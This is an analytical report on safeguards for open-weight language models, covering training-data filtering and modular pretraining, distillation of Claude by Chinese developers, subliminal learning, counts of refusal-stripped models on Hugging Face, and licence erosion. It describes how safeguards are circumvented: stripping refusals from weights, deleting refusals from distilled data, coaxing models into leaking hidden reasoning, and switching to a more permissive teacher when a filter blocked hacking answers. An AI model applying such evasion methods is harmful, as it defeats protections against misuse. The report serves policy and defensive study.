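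GRAM did better than filtering when many labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data, so a filter would let unlabelled virology papers through as general text. The average compute ratio for the removed fields was then 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. Once a module begins to specialise, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from similar text, labelled or not. Real training collections are never perfectly labelled, so this may be GRAM's most useful property.

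The researchers also fine-tuned the models on the removed fields to see whether the knowledge came back. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. An unlearning method applied after training failed again, and most of the lost ability returned. But the test used only about half a million tokens for each field, about 600 times fewer than *Deep Ignorance* used. Roland and colleagues say the test represents an attacker with limited resources, and that a larger effort should partly restore even filtered knowledge.

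They then repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering throughout. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject, and the less it recovered after fine-tuning. Some of the drop in recovery was to be expected, because the fine-tuning data stayed at half a million tokens while the original training data grew. The comparison is also relative, and for misuse, what a model can do matters more than how far it falls behind an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out in their summary of the work that a larger model with the module deleted still has more knowledge of the subject than a smaller one does.

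Nobody has yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow requests as an assistant does (instruction tuning), and that training might weaken the separation between the modules and the rest of the network. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they could help someone carry out a task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is "not sure it ever will". A rival deciding whether to adopt the method has no example of a successful product that uses it.

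### The developer who pretrains has to choose it

Filtering, suppression and GRAM all have to happen during pretraining, so Anthropic, Hugging Face and companies that build on Qwen can't add them after Alibaba has published the weights. They can train Qwen to refuse more requests, or try to make it unlearn something, but those changes are the easiest to undo. Even Z.ai could not have added filtering between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, because the two share a base model.

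If Alibaba did filter its training data, every derivative of the model would start with the same gap in its knowledge, including those whose refusals had been removed. Removing refusals makes a model willing to answer a question about a pathogen, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The stripped models would comply just as often, but many of their answers could be wrong or useless.

The gap left by filtering would last only until someone trained the model on the missing data and shared the new weights. Filtering therefore helps most when few people have both the data and the desire to do this, and when model hubs quickly remove the retrained weights.

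Outsiders can still make the choice easier. O'Brien and colleagues published their filter's code and the trained models, and Glarou and Jaggi released their code, which saves other developers some of the work of using the method. O'Brien and colleagues didn't publish the hazardous documents their filter removed, because a well-sorted collection of them would be just what an attacker needs. Developers could share such material privately, but that requires more trust than publishing a paper.

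### What it costs to filter

Filtering took under 1% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance*. Losing harmless data is a bigger concern. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%, meaning it caught nearly all of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues found no damage on standard tests, though they acknowledge that losing so much text could affect a model in ways those tests miss. They expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

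Filtering out or suppressing one subject weakens a model more on neighbouring subjects than on general questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering out medicine raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44. Suppression raised them by 4.09 and 0.59, while the loss on general questions hardly changed. A company that sells to hospitals or drug makers would notice the damage. Removing a narrow part of virology should do less damage than removing all of medicine, but only if the filter can distinguish that part from related material.

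GRAM could lower the commercial cost. Z.ai could keep the complete model on its own servers, charge vetted biologists for access, and publish the version without the virology module. For the adoption condition, this means Z.ai would earn some revenue from the method instead of only giving up capability. But GRAM would also add a lot of engineering work to a developer's most expensive training run, and Roland and colleagues expect leading companies may prefer to avoid that.

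Mistakes in filtering are also expensive. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter didn't work, and may then have to retrain the model. They cite OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. They also list the web's many languages as an unsolved problem. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* depends on key terms from one set of documents, so a Chinese developer would probably have to build a new list and new training examples for much of its data.

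Many developers already filter their training data in some form. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as examples. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers they examined had said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. A developer that says it filters its data could therefore be doing anything from blocking a few pornographic websites to following the full procedure in *Deep Ignorance*.

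Filtering training data is better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that removed toxic text from the training data and then trained the models to be safe. The filtered models sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. A model needs no special knowledge to be abusive, and examples of abuse may help it learn what to avoid. But few documents explain in detail how to modify a virus, and a model is unlikely to work those details out from the rest of the web.

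### Hacking is a harder case than biology

Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and give hacking as an example. A model has to understand how a software flaw works to repair it, and exploiting the flaw takes much of the same understanding. Removing every document about software flaws from the training data would make a model worse at writing secure code, and it might not prevent attacks, since a model very good at programming could find some flaws by reading the code.

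In GRAM's cybersecurity test, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers on the subject, while the general weights learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting cybersecurity papers. Nobody tested whether it also became worse at finding a flaw or writing an exploit, and an 800-million-parameter model would probably have been too weak to show much either way. The Lisp module shows that GRAM can separate one programming language from others, but it is much easier to recognise which language code is written in than whether it is intended for an attack.

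The commercial incentives to remove hacking ability are also weaker than in biology. Few customers of a general-purpose model would miss detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but coding is one of the main things that Z.ai and its rivals sell. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 never refused the exploit-writing tasks that outsiders set them, so Z.ai has not given up that ability even in post-training, where the change would be easy. It seems unlikely to make the greater effort of removing the ability in pretraining. For hacking, early access for defenders and faster patching look more promising than anything a developer can do to the weights.

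### Testing and proving that a safeguard is there

A buyer or regulator who wanted durable safeguards would need a way to tell whether a model had them. *Open Technical Problems* lists 16 unsolved problems in open-weight safety, several of which concern this kind of checking. The problems fall into five areas: training data, tamper-resistant training, tests under tampering, staged release, and tracing models after release.

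Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Developers who run such tests have to choose which attacks to include, because attackers can vary the training data, the length of training and the method, and a safeguard that withstands one attack may fail against another. Testing only the easiest attacks could reward developers for superficial safeguards. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning and know less about merging, compression and distillation, although people do these things to open models every day.

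Some proposals for staged release would temporarily withhold part of the model. A developer could publish most of the layers and run the rest on its own servers, which would let it watch for misuse before releasing everything. This makes the model slower, because each new token requires an exchange with the server. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, particularly if there are only a few. A developer could instead publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters.

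Proof of training, the area most relevant to influence, uses cryptography to prove how a developer trained a model without revealing the training data. Alibaba could use such a proof to show a customer that it had applied a published filter, and the customer could reward it for doing so. Outsiders otherwise have to take the developer's word or tamper with the finished model to see how quickly the filtered knowledge comes back.

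## Whether copying a model's outputs copies its safety

Filtering and refusal training spread only if another developer decides to use them. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, doesn't require the agreement of that model's developer. It could in principle carry Claude's refusals into Qwen even if Alibaba made no effort to add them. Anthropic says that distilled models acquire Claude's skills but not its safeguards. There is a good deal of evidence that Chinese developers have copied US models on a large scale, but much less about how this affected the safety of their own models.

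### What a student model can learn

Researchers call the copied model the teacher and the model in training the student. An outsider sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict them. For each token, the training penalises the student by

−log p,

where p is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote. If p is 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. If training raises p to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.7. The formula treats working code, a polite tone and a warning about medicines alike, so the student learns whatever the saved answers contain. The distiller chooses the prompts, though, and can throw away any answers it doesn't want.

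A model's answers to ordinary tasks show both its skills and its manner. A model trained on Claude's coding answers may also learn how Claude explains a mistake or admits uncertainty, because those habits appear in nearly all of the answers.

Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, are more useful to a rival than summaries of them. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those given the exact traces outperformed those given only summaries. Closed developers therefore usually hide or summarise the traces.

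Refusals are the easiest safety behavior to leave out of a copy. If a rival collects a million answers and 1% are refusals, it could find most of those 10,000 with a simple search for phrases like "I can't help with that" and delete them. Many refusals never reach the data, because on subjects such as hacking they come mostly from the provider's filter, and a model trained on the data cannot learn much from a blocked request.

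### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of US laboratories, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation and had accessed OpenAI's models through third parties that hid where the requests came from. The News reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

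Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated about 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

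The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave volumes for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
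| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought saved conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax, which had set up a resale service through a shell company.

An exchange with Claude is not the same as a training example. Z.ai used most of its requests to have Claude clean up reasoning Z.ai had already collected. Alibaba added the same instruction to every prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Anthropic says the results helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

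Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as their own models', and saving material for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Besides raising a privacy problem, this could distort tests of Kimi run through Moonshot's service, because some of the refusals and other behaviors that testers record could be Claude's. Tests run on downloaded weights don't have this flaw.

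US agencies backed the general charge in an advisory of 8 September. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and said they had made millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies dated the campaigns to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

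On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that began in early July. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning that was meant to stay hidden, without breaking OpenAI's encryption. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence.

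Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, account details and request metadata that only it and its partners hold. It says some partners saw the same actors on their own services. Large-scale collection is very likely, because several providers and US agencies agree that it happened, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' records. It is far less certain how much the collected text changed any released model, because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows what went into the final training data.

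### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most specific public accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July 2026. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the model, and that Moonshot had tried to hide this (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Fable is Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

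A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Xia joking that this would be a Guinness world record. Anthropic had already launched Fable on 9 June, though a US export-control order kept it off the market from 12 June until 1 July.

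Xia's reply is a good answer to the idea that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, but a weaker answer to the charge that Moonshot used some of Fable's outputs, since a developer can add new data late in post-training. It also doesn't address the possibility that K3 learned from older Claude models. Anthropic's September account supports that possibility better than it supports Kratsios's version. According to the account, Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes in any detail was by Z.ai.

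OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. In Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026), researchers objected that the US government had shown no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

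China's Commerce Ministry also said the accusations lacked evidence. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry adds that many US companies have distilled Chinese models. The two statements are slightly at odds, but the second is plausible because anyone can lawfully download and query an MIT-licensed model, and distillation is a standard technique that companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

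### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can sometimes acquire the teacher's traits even when the outputs never mention them, an effect they called subliminal learning. A developer who deletes every refusal from the training data might therefore still produce a model with some of the teacher's character.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which a teacher model is told in its prompt that it is obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". Its output contains nothing about cats, yet a student model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes shows a fondness for cats too, and even makes cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.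 It appeared mainly when teacher and student had started from the same base model.

A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Let the student start at the shared base weights, and let the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change d. For a given prompt, let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs change when the weights change. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

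ηJᵀJd,

where η is the step size. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply this by d, which gives η‖Jd‖². That can never be negative. So the step moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it, whatever the prompt was about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small step.

The argument fails if the two models have different base weights. The difference in their outputs then reflects all the differences between the models, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers doesn't particularly push it towards the teacher's preferences. Anthropic and Alibaba pretrain their models separately, so a list of numbers or a bare block of code from Claude probably won't make Qwen more honest or more cautious. A student trained on another company's outputs should learn mostly from what is visible in the text.

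Models within one open-weight family share a base. Someone who uses a Qwen model whose safety training has been removed to write mathematics exercises for another Qwen model could conceivably pass on some of the first model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, even if every exercise is harmless. People who make derivatives face this risk, and checking the exercises for harmful content might not reveal it.

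*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, hidden transfer should matter even less for a large developer that trains all the weights. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the original results with GPT models are harder to explain.

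### Do the safeguards come along?

Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer", but it published no refusal rates for a student model before and after distillation. Its own experiments tested ability. A model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. According to ASIS International, Kratsios went further in an April memo, claiming that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately strip out security protocols. But a distiller has little to strip out, because copying a model's outputs doesn't copy its filter, and the distiller can leave refusals out of the training data.

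A student model can also lose its own safeguards, since distillation is a form of fine-tuning and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* that a model distilled this way was less safe than the safety-trained model it started from.

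R1 itself refused few harmful requests, so the result doesn't show what a more cautious teacher would have done. To find out, researchers would need a third model with the same start and the same amount of fine-tuning, but on answers that no AI wrote. Suppose a student refuses 80% of harmful requests at first, 60% after training on Claude's coding answers, and 50% after training on answers by human programmers. Training on Claude's answers would have lowered the student's refusal rate by 20 percentage points, but left it 10 points higher than training on the programmers' answers. Anthropic could then be right that distilled models are less safe, and it would also be true that Claude had passed on part of its caution.

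The behaviour of released models suggests that any inherited caution is weak where it matters most. Z.ai was recording Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning in June, yet its GLM-5.3 later refused none of Saebo and colleagues' hacking requests. Claude relies on a filter for such requests, so GLM may have had little caution to inherit. DeepSeek V3.2 also refused hardly any harmful biology requests, though DeepSeek probably did most of its copying after releasing it.

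Claude's judgement may spread more easily than its refusals. DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics, and Z.ai and Xiaomi also had Claude judge answers. A model trained on such scores learns to give answers Claude rates highly, even if it never sees text Claude wrote. A rival's model could pick up Claude's standards for a clear or honest explanation this way. But the rival writes the rubrics, and may use them to reward behaviour Anthropic would dislike. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects.

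A distilled model plausibly inherits some of its teacher's manner and standards for a good answer, but its refusals depend much more on what its own developer keeps or adds.

### What a teacher's filter keeps out

A closed developer can still affect a student model by withholding answers. K3 was much weaker at building exploits than at general tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, the data would contain plenty of programming but little advanced hacking, which Anthropic's filters block. This explanation is plausible, but the gap could have other causes. Exploit-writing is hard, Moonshot may not have trained K3 for it, and the institutes had switched off the filters on the US models they compared with K3.

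Z.ai's case offers better evidence. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai built hacking challenges from public lists of software flaws and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Anthropic says its filters degraded the results until Z.ai gave up. Z.ai then collected solutions from another US company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them, because it judged that both had weaker safeguards than Fable.

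The filter therefore worked on Fable but did not keep GLM-5.3 from becoming good at hacking. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that by late September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. A distiller needs only one capable teacher model that will answer, so the most permissive leading model largely determines what others can copy.

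### What blocking distillation would change

Anthropic wants governments to deter industrial-scale distillation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have made copying harder. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and new accounts can no longer edit earlier messages in a conversation to extract the hidden reasoning. OpenAI made a similar change and also scans the instructions its models send to other software, where reasoning can leak. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

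These defences hide a model's reasoning but leave its answers visible, so they should reduce the transfer of skill more than the transfer of manner. A rival can still collect Claude's tone, caveats and occasional refusals, but gets less of the material that makes a student model better at hard problems. For someone worried about misuse, that is a fairly good result. However, the defences also hide the reasoning behind refusals, which might have taught a student model to recognise similar requests. O'Shei also objects that customers need to see the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong.

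Cutting off access altogether would stop rivals from copying both the teacher model's skills and its caution. If distilled models keep almost none of that caution, cutting off access sacrifices little safety and slows the spread of dangerous skills. If they keep a useful part of it, the rival's next model might be less capable but also less careful, particularly if its developer replaces Claude's answers with those of a more permissive model. The loss of caution is probably smaller than the loss of capability, since an open-weight developer that wants refusals can train them in with public data and published methods.

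Developers seem unlikely to block distillation completely. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another, and companies can buy saved conversations without querying Claude themselves. Restrictions by one developer also push distillers towards its competitors, as Z.ai's search for a hacking teacher showed. Restrictions would work better if the leading closed developers applied similar filters and shared information about the accounts they ban.

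## What happens to models once they circulate

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that in 2025 Hugging Face held 146 models derived from Granite 3.1, an IBM language model. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's release. The rest were made from other derivatives, in a family tree five generations deep. Any information or restrictions IBM wanted to pass on to the later developers had to reach them through people IBM had never dealt with.

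### What a derivative inherits

A derivative starts with its parent's weights, but its uploader decides what the hub displays about it. Laufer and colleagues collected the public records of 1.86 million models and compared parent models with their derivatives. The records consist of the model card and short tags, such as the licence and the name of the parent model.

Documentation gets thinner with each generation. When parent and child both had a model card, the child's was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, or roughly half as long. About 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording showed that software had written them. A developer's warnings about dangerous uses could easily disappear this way, although the researchers did not check which passages were missing from the shorter cards.

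The records of two models fine-tuned from the same parent also resembled each other more than either resembled the parent's. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. People who make derivatives seem to make the same changes, perhaps because they use the same software and have similar customers.

These records contain nothing about how the models behave. A derivative starts with its parent's refusals, but Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety evaluation of a base model is therefore a poor guide to its derivatives, which nobody has to test before people use them. They are right about refusals, but less so about knowledge that a developer filtered out of the pretraining data. Running the same refusal test on a popular model and a random sample of its derivatives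 would show how much of the original model's caution they usually keep.

### Counting stripped models

Some people make derivatives specifically to remove refusals, which is possible because refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) contains the fullest count of these derivatives, covering January 2024 to early March 2026.

10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face for models stripped of their safeguards. It used 55 terms common in such models' names or descriptions, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and also went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 repositories, the folders in which a hub stores a model's files. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 consisted of 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges with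 other models, and 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

There were thus, on average, about 2.4 compressed copies for every original. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while other producers' models averaged fewer than two.

In November 2025, near the end of the period, a new tool automated most of the work of stripping models. People had been publishing about 89 original stripped models a month, and afterward they published about 338. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055, and 61% of them had published only one model.

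10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a stripped model. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for fraud, hacking, writing malware or similar uses. The other 75% could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all applications, followed by cybersecurity tools and document processing at 16% each.

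These figures count files and projects and don't measure use. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, so the low average suggests that many of these projects have hardly any users. Download figures would be somewhat better evidence, but a single download may never be opened or may serve thousands of a company's customers.

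The counts could also be too high or too low. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so some of the 12,360 repositories may not belong in the count. But a keyword search misses stripped models with unremarkable names. 10a Labs did not search the Chinese hubs ModelScope and Gitee, and no outsider can see copies on private machines. 10a Labs cites two earlier studies that used other methods and found 8,608 and about 11,000 stripped models, so the total depends a good deal on the search method.

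Most stripped models are probably much weaker than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a good laptop, made up 41% of the entries. Legitimate users like small models too. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) surveyed the models that research papers use and found that those with 7 to 8 billion parameters accounted for 44% of the mentions of open-weight language models of known size. A safeguard that worked only in very large models would miss many of the models people run.

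### Why taking down one repository is not enough

A compressed copy is a complete model with its own files, usually under another person's account, and it runs without the original. If Hugging Face deletes the original repository, the copies remain. Some are also on services that Hugging Face does not control, such as the registry of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

10a Labs found that producers and redistributors are mostly different people, with only 24% of producers also publishing compressed copies. Redistributors convert whatever models are public, often automatically and sometimes at other users' request. A producer who deletes a release may still find copies on several other accounts.

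Redistribution is far more concentrated than production. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, and two of them describe themselves as part of the same team. Deleting every original on Hugging Face would mean acting against at least 1,055 producers and would remove about 30% of the originals and compressed copies combined. Deleting the copies on those three accounts would remove about 36%.

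The three accounts are therefore a control point, though probably not a lasting one. Their work takes little skill, and anyone with the original model could compress it again. The accounts also serve ordinary users. One has more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of its repositories were copies of stripped models. Hugging Face would have to judge individual files instead of closing such an account, and uploaders could respond by choosing less obvious names.

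An account called Triangle104 had published 936 of the copies, or 11%, and looked for models advertised as uncensored in their names or descriptions. The account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs does not say who removed them or why, so it may have been the owner.

Very little is known about the effect of removing the 936 files. 10a Labs writes that copies of the models persist elsewhere, but it gives no count. If nobody replaced the files, the average would fall from 2.4 copies per original to about 2.1, so most stripped models would have been as easy to get as before. Some may have lost their only compressed copy. Researchers could find out by checking how many of the 936 are still available in the same format, and whether programmers started fewer new applications afterwards.

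Registries may matter more than any single redistributor. Ollama appeared in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. One family of stripped models, which users can install from Ollama with a single command, powered 30% of the applications. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140–188 a month in late 2025. Growth picked up in mid-2025, when Ollama was maturing, several months before the surge in production of stripped models. The timing fits the idea that use of these models depends more on convenience than on supply, though interest in AI applications of every kind was also growing.

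If Ollama dropped that model family, a determined programmer would find another source, but a beginner following instructions might end up with an ordinary model instead. This would modestly reduce casual misuse, but it would also cause some inconvenience to people with legitimate projects.

Some of the businesses involved are easy to identify. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, paid for a stripped version of a Mistral model. Redistributors then made 73 copies of it. A regulator could order Venice.ai to stop selling the model, but the order would not affect the copies.

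Anthropic and OpenAI control none of these places. They can ask a hub to act, but the hub decides. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, called Hugging Face a potentially influential "chokepoint" when it had just over 300,000 model repositories. It now has more than ten times as many. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that it will stay open to models "from every model builder". Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because it sells the chips that people use to run these models. Nvidia may still remove individual stripped models, but it is unlikely to support the broad restrictions a closed developer might want.

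### Licences as a lever

The licence is a developer's main legal control over copies of its model. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 allows modification, so anyone may remove the refusals from a Qwen model released under it. Alibaba could object only if the uploader left out the required notices.

Other licences add use restrictions. The licence for Google's earlier Gemma models forbids certain uses, including producing sexually explicit content. It also requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to give the recipient a copy of the agreement. The use restrictions depend on this requirement, because a company that has never seen the terms is unlikely to follow them. Google dropped this approach when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

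In practice, the terms often disappear early. Laufer and colleagues looked at 320,065 links between a parent model and a child, and the licence had changed in 15% of them, mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. When the Gemma licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such bans.

Licence terms are lost much more often when programmers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 362,424 links between models and applications in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* and judged that 35.5% broke the terms of the model's licence. Licences written specifically for AI, which usually contain the use restrictions, were kept least often. Only 0.4% of the applications that used models with these licences kept a licence of that type.

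The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the licences are interpreted. On similar links, the researchers found a violation rate of 3.2% using a compatibility table from the European Commission, and 1.1% using one from an earlier study. Both tables were designed for ordinary software. The higher figure reflects a common requirement in AI licences that an application include the model's original terms, even if its own code is under a different licence. An application that omits those terms breaks the licence, but its users may never have done anything the licence forbids.

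A later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in a smaller set of cases. It followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application. Where all three had a known licence, permissive terms lasted through the whole chain in 95.1% of cases. Each type of licence with stricter obligations lasted in under 7%. AI licences lasted from model to application in only 4.2% of cases, and were usually replaced by a permissive licence.

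Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a model for writing code, and had a known licence, 314 did not carry the model's AI licence. Licences of this type can forbid uses such as surveillance, but someone who adopted one of those 314 applications would see no sign of such a ban.

Both studies track labels, which uploaders often get wrong. The later study includes only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Neither shows how often people use a model in a forbidden way. A missing label doesn't cancel the original terms, so the rights holder could still object. But few rights holders will pursue thousands of small projects, most of which have little money to pay damages.

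Carelessness probably explains more of this than defiance. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people meet even the simple conditions of permissive licences. Of the models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (a similar licence), 95.8% came without the licence text. When a model did have the proper notices, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept them. Yet 74% of the applications had complete licence paperwork for their own code, so programmers know how to handle licences but seem not to think of models as having them. Hubs could easily help by automatically attaching the parent's licence to every derivative. That would inform honest users but wouldn't stop anyone who intends to break the terms.

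### Who has to obey the Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, whose weights it released on 27 July 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, compared it with the licence for Kimi K2, which only required very large products to display the model's name. The new licence keeps a similar rule and adds a much stronger one for companies that sell access to the model. The text that Moonshot AI published with the weights treats users as follows:

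| User | Duty under the licence | Could Moonshot enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A business selling access to models, with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months | Sign a separate agreement before any commercial use | Yes, since it advertises the service |
| A product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display "Kimi K3" prominently | Usually, if someone notices |
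| A company using the model only internally | Keep the notices and obey the law | Hardly, since nobody outside can see |
| An anonymous person with a private copy | Keep the notices and obey the law | No |

The newsletter Interconnected pointed out that the revenue threshold for hosts is so low that nearly every cloud company exceeds it. Few people can run K3 themselves because its files take up 1.56 terabytes, so the threshold gives Moonshot power over ordinary use. Seven providers offered K3 through OpenRouter on the day of release. Three days later, TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft's cloud customers could use it through Fireworks, a company that hosts models. By late August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services,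 according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026).

Moonshot could use the same agreements to make hosts run a classifier or report abuse. The public licence requires neither, and it lists no forbidden uses, though it requires users to obey the law. The terms of the separate agreements are private, so some may include safety conditions. A closed developer such as Anthropic is not a party to these contracts, but its customers and its government could press the cloud companies to ask for such conditions. Interconnected adds that US officials can restrict a contract with Moonshot more easily than a download.

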